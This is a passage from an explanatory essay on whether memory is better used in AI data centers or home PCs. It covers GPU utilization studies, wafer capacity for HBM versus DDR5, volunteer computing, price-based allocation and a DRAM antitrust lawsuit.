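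Better software has also reduced the waste in KV caches. The simplest way to store a cache is to reserve enough memory for the longest conversation the model allows. For the 80-layer model described earlier, room for 64,000 tokens takes about 21 gigabytes, even if the user stops after 2,000 tokens and needs only 0.7 gigabytes. In 2023 the serving program vLLM introduced a method called PagedAttention, which divides the cache into small blocks and adds them as the conversation grows, so only the last block is partly empty. Yu and colleagues write that mainstream serving programs now work this way.

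Some waste remains because operators plan for rare long requests. *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving* (2026) found that 80% of requests in a dataset from Microsoft's cloud fit in 2,000 tokens and 95% in 8,000, while operators set up their servers for 64,000 or more. It calculates that a processor with room for 16 conversations at the longer limit could hold 128 at a limit of 8,000, and proposes sending short and long requests to separate servers. The eightfold gain assumes that operators reserve enough memory for every conversation to reach the limit. Cautious operators might do this to avoid running out, but PagedAttention makes it unnecessary, so the usual waste should be smaller.

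PagedAttention doesn't help when a model has no users, because the model's weights stay in memory and other models on the same processor normally can't use its pool of cache blocks. Yu and colleagues found that dividing processors among models in this way could leave half of the memory occupied but unused.

### How busy the processors are

Companies that host many AI models often have models sitting idle. In a month of traffic at one such company, Novita AI, Yu and colleagues found that models were idle over 70% of the time on average. They add that other studies of such services commonly find processors busy less than 30% of the time.

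The Chinese technology company Ant Group has published an even starker example. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,000 of the company's rarely used AI services, which held some 4,000 processors. About 3,000 of these received no real requests. Ant kept them ready for tests, or in case it needed to go back to an earlier version of a model. The 1,100 that did receive requests were idle for 48% of an ordinary week, not counting the first minute of each gap. Altogether, no more than about 14% of the processors' time went on requests or the minute after them. Because the researchers chose services with little traffic, Ant's whole fleet must be busier.

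DeepSeek's main public service was much busier. On one day in February 2025, it occupied 278 servers at its peak and about 227 on average, or 82% of the peak, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a copy of the company's account. At night, when fewer people were using the service, DeepSeek moved the spare servers to research and training. These figures count servers assigned to the service, each of which could still have had spare capacity.

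Companies that run AI for their own purposes report much lower use. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of respondents whose organizations ran AI in production said the GPUs they used were idle at least half the time. The September survey had only 102 respondents, who estimated idle time rather than measuring it. But adding the July and August surveys brings the total to 385 respondents and the share to 79%, according to 机器之心's *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026). VentureBeat is a news outlet, so it has less reason to exaggerate the problem than a company that sells a solution.

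Much of the other evidence comes from such companies. Gil put average GPU use in Cast AI's sample at 5%. ClearML (2025), which sells software for managing GPUs, announced that 35% of the firms it surveyed struggled with utilization. In December 2026, an executive at ScaleOps, another company in this business, said that the shortage had spread to ordinary processors and memory while capacity that customers had paid for went unused (Stevens, 2026, *Poor resource utilization leaves AI capacity idle amid shortages*). VentureBeat's surveys suggest that these vendors are right about underuse in general, but not that 5% is typical.

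According to the Chinese article on VentureBeat's surveys, many companies have idle GPUs because they bought them during the earlier shortage for fear of missing out, but their staff preferred the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models run on their developers' servers or in large clouds, and companies can't install them on their own GPUs. Among companies that had idle GPUs and planned to add a new AI platform, 90% were considering public clouds and model providers, and only 8% were considering a cluster of their own. Their demand is therefore moving to the kind of shared service that Altman favors, but the memory they bought earlier is still in the idle machines.

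### Why AI capacity sits idle

Sudden changes in demand are a large part of the problem. *Valve* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Tencent and Peking University, describes processors that switch back and forth between idle and fully busy. Users expect a fast answer, so operators install enough processors for the busiest moments. They can't simply switch off the spare ones between peaks. Ant's researchers found that starting a large model from scratch took over four minutes, and few people would wait that long for a chatbot.

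Operators also lose much of the benefit of sharing when they divide their processors into separate pools. Ant, for example, assigned different processors to live requests and to work that could wait, so a job in one queue couldn't use idle processors in the other. Separate pools for each model or region have the same effect. The thousand occasional users in the earlier example needed about 73 machines when they shared one pool. Ten pools of a hundred users would need 130 machines in total, and each machine would be busy 38% of the time instead of 68%.

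Idle GPUs may also be in the wrong place. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's clusters that found many idle GPUs scattered across different machines. Some had too few ordinary processors beside them or were too far apart on the network to work together, and users had reserved others.

Breakdowns waste memory even when it is full, because a long training run that fails loses the work done since its last saved copy. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's estimate that as little as 60% of the power data centers consume goes to actual AI work and that failures and restarts use 10%. These are shares of electricity rather than memory.

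Some AI chips have sat unused because no data center was ready for them. On a podcast with Altman in late 2025, Nadella said Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", TechRadar reported. He blamed a lack of power and of "warm shells", meaning buildings ready for the equipment. The HBM in an AI processor is part of the same package, so it can't be used elsewhere while the processor waits. During that time, the memory in those chips was used less than the memory in even a rarely used home PC. Microsoft may have solved this problem since then.

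### What the remedies gained

DeepSeek's night shift is the simplest remedy, but it works only when demand falls for hours at a time. Tencent's Valve system can use much shorter gaps. It runs non-urgent work, such as processing documents, on the same processors as live services, and pauses it within a millisecond when a live request arrives. On 8,054 GPUs, this raised average utilization by 34.6%, which Liu and colleagues equate to saving 2,170 GPUs. The saving suggests that 34.6% is a relative increase, so a cluster that had been busy 40% of the time would then be busy about 54% of the time. Users of the live services waited less than 5% longer for the first token.

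Operators can also move work between pools. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system that forecasts demand for each model in each region and adjusts the number of copies of the model to match. The system sends non-urgent requests to processors with few live users.

Ant's system puts a model to sleep when it has had no requests for a while, moving its weights from the AI processor's memory to the server's ordinary DRAM and lending the processor to another job. Waking the model takes about four seconds. In a simulation based on a week of real traffic to the 1,100 processors, the system could lend out 38% of their time. If models had to start from disk, which takes about four minutes, the share would be below 8%. The researchers call the 38% an upper bound because it assumes, among other things, that another job is always waiting. The method frees scarce memory on the processors, but it needs ordinary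 DRAM, which is also scarce, to hold the sleeping weights.

Sharing a processor's memory among models has produced the largest reported gains. The Prism system takes memory from models with few requests and gives it to those that need more room for their caches. Two companies tested it by sending copies of the same live requests to two identical clusters, one with Prism and one without. At one company, each GPU produced 3.89 times as many tokens with Prism, and at the other, revenue per GPU was 2.86 times as high. These companies host many models, some of them rarely used. A service that runs one popular model on all its processors has much less to gain.

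For ordinary servers, the main proposal is to let several machines share a pool of memory. Compute Express Link, or CXL, is a connection that lets a processor use memory outside its own server almost as if it were inside. The extra distance adds 70 to 90 billionths of a second to an operation that normally takes tens of billionths. When Li and colleagues imitated a similar delay in tests of 158 programs, 21% ran more than a quarter slower. Their Pond system therefore predicts which programs can tolerate the delay and which memory customers won't use, and it uses the pool only for those programs and that unused memory.

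In simulations, Pond reduced the DRAM needed by 7%. That would save a large cloud company hundreds of millions of dollars, but it is small compared with the half of their rented memory that many customers don't touch. Bigger pools wouldn't help much. In a simpler simulation that ignored the loss of speed, a pool shared by 32 processors saved 12% of the memory, and one shared by 64 saved 13%.

### How much of the data center's advantage survives

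In the earlier comparison, someone who ran a 60-gigabyte model at home for 1.2 hours a day took up 1,240 gigabyte-hours of memory per hour of use, about 250 times as much as an hour of use on a well-used server. When demand is low, a server's memory is idle for longer, and fewer people share each copy of the weights when it is in use, so batching saves less memory.

The next table repeats the calculation for other servers. The shares of time are rough values based on the measurements above, and the numbers of users are assumptions.

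| Server | Users at once | Time busy | GB-hours per hour of use | Home use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public service | 64 | 80% | 3.7 | 340 |
| Earlier example | 64 | 60% | 4.9 | 250 |
| Less popular model at a hosting company | 8 | 30% | 32 | 39 |
| Rarely used model | 1 | 15% | 413 | 3 |
| Company cluster at Cast AI's average | 1 | 5% | 1,240 | 1 |

A big public service uses memory so much better than a home PC that its exact utilization hardly matters. If it were busy only 40% of the time, its advantage would still be about 170 to one. A company cluster with one user at a time and Cast AI's average utilization of 5% has no advantage. Someone who runs the model at home for eight hours a night needs 186 gigabyte-hours of memory per hour of use, less than half as much as the rarely used model on a server.

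Altman's argument therefore holds for a service like ChatGPT, but not for everything called the cloud. Memory makers sell to both kinds of data center, so some of the memory may be poorly used. Still, data centers would have to waste nearly all of their memory to lose their advantage over home PCs. If half of it sat idle and the other half ran a large public service, data centers would still produce about 170 times as much AI work per gigabyte as home PCs that run a model for 1.2 hours a day.

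The idle clusters weaken the case for getting more memory from home PCs. The clusters' memory is already attached to AI processors, and companies could use it by renting out the machines or sharing them among more models.

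## Whether PC memory could become AI memory

Unlike the memory in those idle company clusters, the memory in home PCs isn't attached to AI processors, and Altman's argument fails if PC memory can't be redirected to AI data centers. Memory that people already own is close to useless there, but future production is more promising because a manufacturer can use the same wafer to make memory for either PCs or servers.

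### Memory people already own

An AI processor has built-in HBM and no slot for a memory stick. AI servers also contain ordinary processors that feed data to the AI chips, and many of these use DDR5, but sticks from a home PC won't work there either.

Desktop PCs use unbuffered modules, in which the memory chips take commands straight from the processor. Most servers use registered modules, or RDIMMs, which have an extra chip that receives the commands and passes them on, so one processor can control much more memory. The two kinds of DDR5 module run on different voltages and have notches in different places, so a desktop module doesn't fit into an RDIMM slot. Laptop modules are shorter, and many thin laptops have LPDDR5X chips soldered to the main board instead of modules.

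Server modules also have extra chips for error correction. For every 64 bits of data, a typical DDR5 server module stores up to 16 more, which the server uses to find and repair flipped bits. Ordinary PC modules lack these chips. DDR5 corrects some errors inside each chip, but not errors on the way to the processor. A flipped bit may do no harm in a game, but a company with thousands of servers has to expect such errors all the time.

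A workshop could remove the chips from PC memory sticks and solder them onto server modules. It would have to test every chip, and many would be the wrong kind, because PC sticks mostly use chips with eight or sixteen data lines, while large server modules commonly use chips with four.

Each PC also holds very little memory by data center standards. Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026) describe 32 gigabytes as "twice as much as the average PC", which puts the average at about 16 gigabytes. The same remarks mention a new Nvidia system with up to 12 terabytes of DDR5 in one rack, as much as about 750 average PCs hold.

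Collecting the memory from every home computer in the United States would yield less than a month of the world's DRAM production. Urban and Roth's survey implies that American homes have about 185 million computers in use. At 16 gigabytes each, they hold about 3 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that the world can make about 40 exabytes of DRAM in 2026.

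Data centers reuse old memory from their own servers. When a cloud company replaces its machines, the new processors take DDR5, so the old DDR4 modules no longer fit. The modules can instead plug into a card with a CXL controller, and the processor reaches them over the CXL link, with the kind of delay that Microsoft's Pond researchers studied. Microsoft engineers built a prototype server like this in 2024 to avoid some of the pollution from making new memory, and the chip company Marvell offers a controller that accepts DDR4. No public total seems to exist for the memory recovered this way, but home PCs have presumably supplied almost none of it, since the modules come from retired servers.

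A used memory stick from a PC is most useful in another PC, where it fits and can replace a new one. That helps data centers a little, because factories have one less PC stick to make.

### What the same wafer can become

The first manufacturing steps for DDR5, LPDDR5X and HBM are much the same. Micron has DDR5 and LPDDR5X products on its newest production process and plans to use that process for the HBM generation after HBM4. A factory can therefore shift wafers and clean-room space (the dust-free halls where it makes chips) from one product to another.

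Switching production from PC memory to HBM takes months. A manufacturer has to choose the product before it starts a wafer, because the two types of chip have different circuit patterns and a half-finished PC chip can't become HBM. An ordinary DRAM wafer spends about three months in the factory. HBM takes a month or two longer, because the manufacturer also has to run connections vertically through the chips, stack them and test the stacks. This extra work needs its own equipment and space. Micron is preparing a plant for it in Singapore and expects the plant to add meaningfully to its HBM supply in 2027.

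Building new clean rooms takes much longer. Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) forecast the first wafers from a new Idaho factory in mid-2027, a second Idaho factory running by the end of 2028, and supply from New York in 2030 or later. Some manufacturers have found space sooner by converting clean rooms from flash to DRAM. For the next year or two, taking capacity from another product will often be the quickest way to make more AI memory.

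HBM needs far more of that capacity per gigabyte than DDR5 does. In December 2025 Micron put the ratio at three to one and said it would rise with each generation. In May 2026 the company's operations chief described it as more than three to one, according to S&P Global (2026). The newspaper estimate that TrendForce relayed uses four to one.

The difference has two main causes. The vertical connections take up room on each chip, so a wafer holds fewer gigabytes, and stacking multiplies the losses because one badly bonded layer can ruin a whole stack. Micron's 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack has 12 layers. If each layer had a 2% chance of bonding badly, a hypothetical but modest failure rate, only about 78% of the stacks would work.

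The table shows roughly how much of each product a manufacturer could make with the capacity it now uses for one gigabyte of PC memory. The figure for server DDR5 allows for the error-correction chips.

| Product | Gigabytes |
|---|---|
| LPDDR5X for servers | About 1 |
| DDR5 for servers | About 0.8 |
| GDDR7, the memory on new graphics cards | 0.6 |
| HBM | 0.25 to 0.33 |

HBM takes more wafer capacity per gigabyte than DDR5, but its speed makes up for much of the difference. Nvidia's B200 can read about 42 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte of memory, while a 32-gigabyte desktop with two fast DDR5 sticks can read 3. For the same wafer capacity, HBM therefore delivers around four times as much data per second.

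The wafer ratio still reduces the data center's lead over home PCs, which the earlier comparison measured in gigabyte-hours. If the server keeps everything in HBM, every ratio in that comparison must be divided by three or four. At three to one, the well-used server's lead over someone who runs a model for 1.2 hours a day falls from about 250 times to about 83 times, which is still very large. Its lead over an owner whose agents work through long tasks for eight hours a night falls from 4.4 times to 1.5 times, and at four to one it nearly disappears. A company cluster that serves one user at a time and is busy 5% of the time was level with the occasional home user in gigabyte-hours, but at three to one it needs three times as much wafer capacity for each hour of use.

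### How much AI memory PCs could provide

PCs take about a tenth of the world's DRAM. IDC counted 62.7 million PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, according to Silva's *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*. That rate would make about 250 million a year. IDC's forecast of an 11.3% fall for the full year, reported in EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026), gives nearly the same total if 2025 shipments were about 285 million. At 16 gigabytes each, 250 million PCs need 4 exabytes, or 10% of the estimated world total of 40.

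The data centers' share is less certain. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, a summary for the research firm Gartner, expected servers to take 38% of DRAM gigabytes in 2026. Micron expected data centers to pass 50% for the first time, though its figure seems to combine DRAM and flash. The firms may also define "servers" differently. Still, the share is rising, and DIGITIMES's *DRAM連漲10個月 2027年伺服器需求佔比衝6成以上* (2026) forecasts that it will pass 60% in 2027.

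These shares give a rough figure for one year's growth in data centers' memory use. Micron's chief executive, Mehrotra (2026), said in *$MU Micron Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Conference Call* that memory shipments to data centers in 2026 would be more than double those of two years earlier. Doubling in two years means growing by about 41% a year. If data centers use half of the 40 exabytes in 2026, then at that rate they used about 14 exabytes in 2025, and the increase is about 6 exabytes. With Gartner's share, the increase is about 4.5 exabytes.

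The next table shows what would happen if manufacturers diverted part of a year's PC memory to data centers. The second and third columns assume they make ordinary server memory, one gigabyte for each gigabyte taken from PCs. The last column assumes they make only HBM, one gigabyte for every three taken from PCs.

| Part of PC memory diverted | Ordinary server memory | Share of one year's data-center growth | HBM instead |
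|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.4 EB | 7–9% | 0.13 EB |
| Half | 2 EB | 34–45% | 0.67 EB |
| All | 4 EB | 68–90% | 1.3 EB |

Taking a tenth of all PC memory would cover data-center growth for about a month. Taking half would cover it for four or five months, and PC makers would have to sell half as many computers or fit each with half as much memory. Even if nobody made another PC, the memory would cover less than a year of growth.

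The amounts look more useful when compared with the fast memory on AI processors. Cloud companies will use about 3 exabytes of HBM and GDDR7 in 2026, according to the newspaper estimate. Diverting a tenth of PC memory to HBM would add about 4% to that, and diverting half would add 22%.

Home PCs alone would yield less memory, since offices and schools buy a large part of the 250 million PCs. If homes buy half, all the amounts in the table would be half as large. But the estimate leaves out graphics cards and memory sticks sold separately, which would add to the total.

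People could end up buying a lot of extra memory to run AI on their PCs, which is Altman's main concern. Micron says the recommended minimum for PCs that can run AI agents is 32 gigabytes. If every PC sold in a year had 32 gigabytes instead of 16, that would take another 4 exabytes, close to a year of data-center growth based on Gartner's share figure. If only one buyer in twenty made the change, it would take 0.2 exabytes, or half a percent of world output. His worry is reasonable if local AI becomes common, but today's enthusiasts make little difference.

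### How much has already moved

Manufacturers and buyers have already made a shift about as large as the one in the first row of the table. An 11.3% fall in PC shipments means about 32 million fewer computers than in 2025. Those computers would have used about half an exabyte of memory. In the third quarter alone, shipments were 15.8 million lower than a year earlier, equivalent to a quarter of an exabyte.

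Some of that fall has other causes. PC makers and shops had stocked up in the first half of the year to get ahead of price rises, so they needed fewer new machines in the third quarter, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). PC processors were also in short supply, according to Chen's *Memory crunch deepens PC slump* (2026). In March, Pant tried to isolate the effect of the memory shortage, and forecast that it would eliminate 7% of the demand for gigabytes in phones and PCs.

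Most of the memory that data centers gained came from growth in output rather than from cuts to PCs. Mehrotra expected the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a low to mid-20s percentage in 2026. Growth of 23% would add about 7.5 exabytes, and the data-center growth estimated above would use 60–80% of that. But Counterpoint estimated that third-quarter shipments were only about 4% above the year before, which suggests that the full-year figure may be too high. If so, more of the data centers' gain must have come from cuts to other buyers' supply.

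TrendForce's accounts of individual quarters fit this pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, manufacturers used their added capacity mainly for servers, according to Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026). TelecomLead's *DRAM Revenue Soars 81% to $97 bn as AI Server Demand* reports that they prioritized large registered modules, leaving limited supply for PC and phone makers. These modules contain DDR5, so in this part of the shift, each gigabyte PCs lose adds nearly a gigabyte to servers.

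Micron's phone and PC business shipped less memory in each of the three quarters to early September. In the last quarter, it was the only Micron business whose shipments fell, but it had the highest operating margin, at 88%, compared with 76% for the unit that serves the big cloud companies. Low margins therefore don't explain why Micron is shipping less memory for phones and PCs. The figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*.

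Contracts probably explain part of this. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on prices and volumes for all the HBM it would make in 2026, so it couldn't raise those prices when the shortage got worse or easily move the wafers back to PCs. Phone and PC makers paid the new prices or bought less. Prices do move memory to data centers, as Altman would want, but partly through orders that cloud companies placed long before anyone knew how much each gigabyte would be worth.

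### Using idle memory where it is

People could leave the memory in home PCs and send AI work to it over the internet. Volunteers have lent out idle home computers for decades. From 1999 to 2020, SETI@home used them to search radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilizations. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, attracted so many volunteers early in the Covid pandemic that its network could do more than a billion billion calculations a second, more than any supercomputer of the time.

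Both projects divided their work into pieces that one PC could process alone for hours, so slow internet connections hardly mattered. A large language model is harder to divide, because every token has to pass through all of its layers in order.

Home connections are far too slow for one PC to use another's memory as its own. A gigabit fiber line carries 0.125 gigabytes a second, about 770 times less than two sticks of fast DDR5. A cable connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second carries about 38,000 times less than the DDR5. A PC can read the 35 gigabytes of weights in a compressed 70-billion-weight model from its own memory in a little over a third of a second. Fetching them from a neighbor's PC would take nearly five minutes for every token over fiber and about four hours over cable.

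Petals, a system that an international group of researchers released in 2022, does not move the model's weights between computers. Each volunteer's computer holds some of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next computer. For a model of this size, the result is typically 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Even the cable connection can upload that in 7 milliseconds.

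Suppose five PCs each hold a fifth of the model, and a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel between homes. Each token needs six trips, including one from the user and one back, which take about 0.34 seconds including upload time. Reading the weights on all five PCs takes another 0.36 seconds. The group could therefore generate at most 1.4 tokens a second for one user, about half as fast as a single PC with enough memory for the whole model. Its total output can be higher, because while one PC works on that user's token, the others can work on tokens for other users.

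Real tests gave similar speeds. Petals, which runs models on volunteers' graphics cards, generated about one token a second with BLOOM (176 billion weights) and later up to six with Llama 2 (70 billion). Graphics cards read their memory much faster than a PC reads DDR5, so the network caused more of the delay.

Long prompts are a bigger problem, because each PC has to pass on 16 kilobytes for every token in the prompt. A prompt of 10,000 tokens comes to 164 megabytes, which takes over a minute to upload at 20 megabits a second, and four of the five PCs have to do this in turn. The PCs can overlap some of this work by splitting the prompt into pieces, but an agent that keeps reading new files would still spend most of its time waiting.

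Volunteers also switch their computers off. Urban and Roth's figures suggest that the average desktop is on about 70% of the time. If a model is split across five PCs that are on at independent times, all five are available only 17% of the time. Keeping four copies of each part of the model would raise this to 96%, but would take four times as much memory. If half the memory in American home computers is free, that is about 1.5 exabytes, of which less than 0.4 exabytes would be usable with four copies.

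Pooling memory with strangers also gives up the privacy that makes local AI attractive. Volunteers whose computers hold the model's layers may be able to reconstruct a user's text from the numbers those computers process, and a dishonest volunteer could alter the answers.

Later projects avoid some of these problems. A program called exo splits a model among computers in the same home or office, where messages take around a millisecond and the text stays on the owner's network. In 2025, the company Prime Intellect used computers around the world to help train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Each contributor ran a whole copy of the model and produced practice answers for the training, so no user was waiting for the next token. This is closer to how Folding@home works and suits any large job that isn't urgent. However, each contributor needs enough memory for the entire model.

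Even then, the electricity can cost more than the work is worth. At its ceiling of 64 tokens a second, a DDR5 desktop running Qwen3.6 35B-A3B could write about 1.8 million tokens in eight hours. If it draws 150 watts, it uses 1.2 kilowatt-hours, which cost about 20 cents at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. In SemiAnalysis' cheapest test, a data center could produce as many tokens from DeepSeek's much larger model for about 15 cents, including the cost of the hardware. Volunteers may still donate electricity to a cause they like, as they did for Folding@home. Most owners would do better to use their spare memory to run a small model for themselves, which doesn't require extra copies or trust in strangers.

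## Whether high utilization means good allocation

Even if every gigabyte kept out of a PC could reach a data center, the busiest use of memory might not be the best one. Good allocation depends on what people get out of the hours memory is in use, and utilization measures only the number of hours.

### What the last gigabyte is worth

A 30-day month has 720 hours. In a home PC that someone uses 5% of the time, 16 gigabytes of memory is in use for 36 of those hours. In a data center that is busy 60% of the time, the same amount of memory is in use for 432. The table adds an invented dollar value for each hour.

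| Where the 16 GB is | Hours of use a month | Value of an hour | Value of the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A freelance video editor's PC | 36 | $3.00 | $108 |
| A data center | 432 | $0.10 | $43 |
| The PC of someone who keeps many browser tabs open | 36 | $0.20 | $7 |

The editor loses money when too little memory slows a job, while the person with the tabs waits a few seconds for a page to reload. Both use the memory 5% of the time, but it does the most good in the editor's PC and the least in the other. Altman's figure doesn't measure this difference. At these values, home use is the better allocation if an hour is worth more than $1.20.

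The values to compare are those of additional memory. Whether AI as a whole is worth more than gaming as a whole doesn't settle where the next wafer should go. The first 8 gigabytes make a PC usable, while the last 8 may only save a little waiting. Data centers have diminishing returns too. They handle urgent requests first, and an operator can raise utilization at night by running jobs that are barely worth the electricity.

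Suppose that over its lifetime the first 16 gigabytes of memory in a home PC is worth $600 to the owner, the second 16 is worth $200 and the third $30, and that a data center would get $300 of value from each. Altman would then be right that the second and third are better used in the data center, but the first should stay in the PC even if it is idle 95% of the time.

### Having memory ready

An umbrella may be open for 1% of the year. Its owner buys it to have it by the door when the rain starts. A stock of shared umbrellas across town would be in use much more of the time but less useful to someone about to get wet. It wouldn't save many umbrellas either, because everyone needs one at the same time.

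Spare memory in a PC has the same kind of value, because it lets the owner open a huge file or start a game without first closing other programs. Counting only the hours when the memory is in use leaves out the value of having it available the rest of the time.

Data centers also provide readiness. ChatGPT can answer at three in the morning, and in the earlier example of ten thousand people sharing machines, the pool ran short only 0.1% of the time. Someone with a good connection who asks an AI model occasional questions loses very little by sharing. Readiness is a better argument for memory at home when the work can't easily be done elsewhere, as with a program already running on the PC or a model that has to work offline. A fair comparison also has to count the readiness that a data center's spare servers provide, since some of them, like the umbrella, are idle so that they're available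 when needed.

### What prices already do

Nobody can measure what an hour of memory is worth to each user, but a price makes people act on what they know about its worth to them. The economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* gives the classic account, using tin as an example. When tin becomes scarce, its users don't have to know why. The higher price leads those who can most easily do without it to use less, which leaves more for the others.

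Applied to memory, this reasoning makes Altman's appeal unnecessary. If AI companies value memory more than PC buyers do, they will outbid PC buyers, and factories will make more of what AI companies want. Many households have already put off buying a computer or settled for less memory. Someone who still pays $675 for 32 gigabytes presumably wants it badly, even if they rarely use all of it.

PC buyers are paying enough to compete with AI data centers for memory capacity. A gigabyte of HBM takes as much wafer capacity as three or four gigabytes of PC memory. At the average retail price in late November, about $21 a gigabyte, that much PC memory sells for $63 to $84. TrendForce expects a gigabyte of HBM4 to cost $24 to $44 in 2027. Shops and the companies that assemble memory sticks keep part of the retail price, but if the chipmaker got only half, the capacity would still earn $32 to $42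 as PC memory. HBM also costs more to make. Big PC brands may pay less than these retail prices imply, but Micron's margins are higher on phones and PCs than on sales to the big cloud companies, which also suggests that PC buyers can compete.

If prices are a good guide to value, the people still buying PC memory aren't taking it from buyers who value it much more. Altman therefore needs a reason to think prices understate the value of AI. But the better-known objections to allocating memory by price mostly favor households.

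### When the highest bidder isn't the best user

Buyers' bids depend on their budgets as well as their needs. In 1977 the economist Martin Weitzman compared selling a scarce good at the market price with giving everyone an equal share. He found that prices get the good to those who need it most when needs vary widely and incomes don't, while equal shares do better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. Needs for memory vary widely, which favors prices, but buyers' budgets vary widely too.

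Suppose a school has $300,000 for laptops that used to cost $600, of which $60 was for memory. If the memory now costs four times as much, each laptop costs $780, and the school can buy 384 instead of 500. The other 116 pupils go without because the school's budget is fixed, which doesn't show that they value a laptop less than a cloud company values the memory. Families also face higher prices directly. According to 何 (2026), in *三星美光SK海力士遭控操縱記憶體價格 面臨反壟斷集體訴訟*, a lawsuit over memory prices cites Apple, which blamed the cost of memory and storage when it raised iPad and Mac prices.

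A good argument for data centers is that they let someone with an old laptop or a cheap phone use a hosted model that they could never afford to run at home. Data center operators' bids for memory therefore partly reflect the wants of people with little money, although those people get access to AI rather than a working computer.

In June 2026 an industry coalition concerned about cars, medical equipment and telecommunications asked the Trump administration to intervene (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). Memory is a small part of the cost of a car or a scanner, so their manufacturers can usually afford to outbid almost anyone for the little they need. But many of these products use older kinds of DRAM that the big memory makers are phasing out, and switching to another kind can mean redesigning and retesting the product.

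SEMI, a chip industry trade group that includes the three big memory makers, replied in July that intervention would only make the shortage worse (Constantin, 2026, *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling*). It suggested tax deductions on consumer electronics instead (Morales, 2026, *SK hynix, Samsung, Micron among semiconductor industry group lobbying against government intervention*). Deductions would help households bid against data centers, but they wouldn't add any memory. While supply is fixed, much of the money would probably go to the memory makers through higher prices.

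Long contracts also weaken the link between price and need. Buyers of Micron's HBM for 2026, for example, had agreed on the price before most of the increase. Buyers who expect further increases also have a reason to stockpile, and their early orders help raise prices. Stockpiled memory is not used at all, so its utilization is lower than that of memory in even a rarely used home PC. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* describes how the makers began asking buyers who their own customers were and how much those customers had ordered.

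AI companies also pay for much of their memory with money they haven't yet earned from customers. In November 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI's revenue would reach a rate of more than $20 billion a year by the end of that year and that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those figures are a year old, but they show how far ahead of its sales the company was planning. This isn't improper, since investors pay for most new industries before the customers arrive. But it means these companies are bidding for memory based on a forecast of demand, whereas gamers are bidding based on what they want now.

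The forecast may also be based partly on purchases that Nvidia itself financed. TechSpot's *Samsung, Micron, and SK Hynix are accused of conspiring* (2026) mentions long-standing accusations that Nvidia finances its own customers, and says that many data-center GPUs are sitting in warehouses. If so, Freedman had good reason to doubt that data-center construction would continue at the same pace.

### Three makers and a lawsuit

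Prices are a poor guide to scarcity if sellers are holding back supply. On 25 June 2026, 17 consumers and small businesses from five US states sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, accusing them of conspiring to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM. According to LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026), the complaint alleges that the three companies had more than 91% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and that prices rose 697% over 18 months. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit* (2026) gives the alleged rise as about 700% over four years.

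Buyers suing Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron say the companies cut supply "contrary to all economic and business logic" while prices soared, in a complaint quoted by MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026). Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed* reports that the companies called the suit a "repackaged version" of one they had already defeated. On 14 November, Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, let the suit go ahead.

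Competitors may lawfully make the same decision at about the same time, so the buyers have to give reasons to suspect an agreement. Wise agreed with the companies that their shift to HBM wasn't enough, because HBM was more profitable when the shift began. She was more impressed by what the complaint alleges about the following:

- Contracts: all three companies locked in HBM supply for the long term, while Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly refused long-term agreements with big buyers of conventional DRAM.
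- Older memory: all three decided within one quarter of 2025 to stop making DDR4, when many customers still used it.
- Factories: Samsung and Micron delayed or halted new DRAM plants.
- Crucial: Micron closed its consumer brand at a time of record prices.
- Questions to customers: in January 2026 all three adopted nearly identical questions about what buyers wanted the memory for.

Wise wrote that the questions "strongly support a plausible inference of conspiracy". The questions are apparently the checks that Tom's Hardware had described as a defense against hoarding, with each maker carrying them out individually. A wish to stop hoarding would explain why all three makers asked the questions, but not why they used almost the same words. Still, the companies could have copied a questionnaire without agreeing to limit production.

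The closure of Crucial looks like weaker evidence, because Micron still sells DRAM to other companies that make PC memory. The production cuts that began in late 2022 also have an innocent explanation, since memory prices were collapsing at the time and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year.

Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* stressed that the ruling is not a finding of guilt. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. In 2022 a federal appeals court applied the same test to an earlier suit against the same companies and upheld its dismissal. The companies have until 7 December to answer the new complaint, and the first case management conference is set for 12 January 2027.

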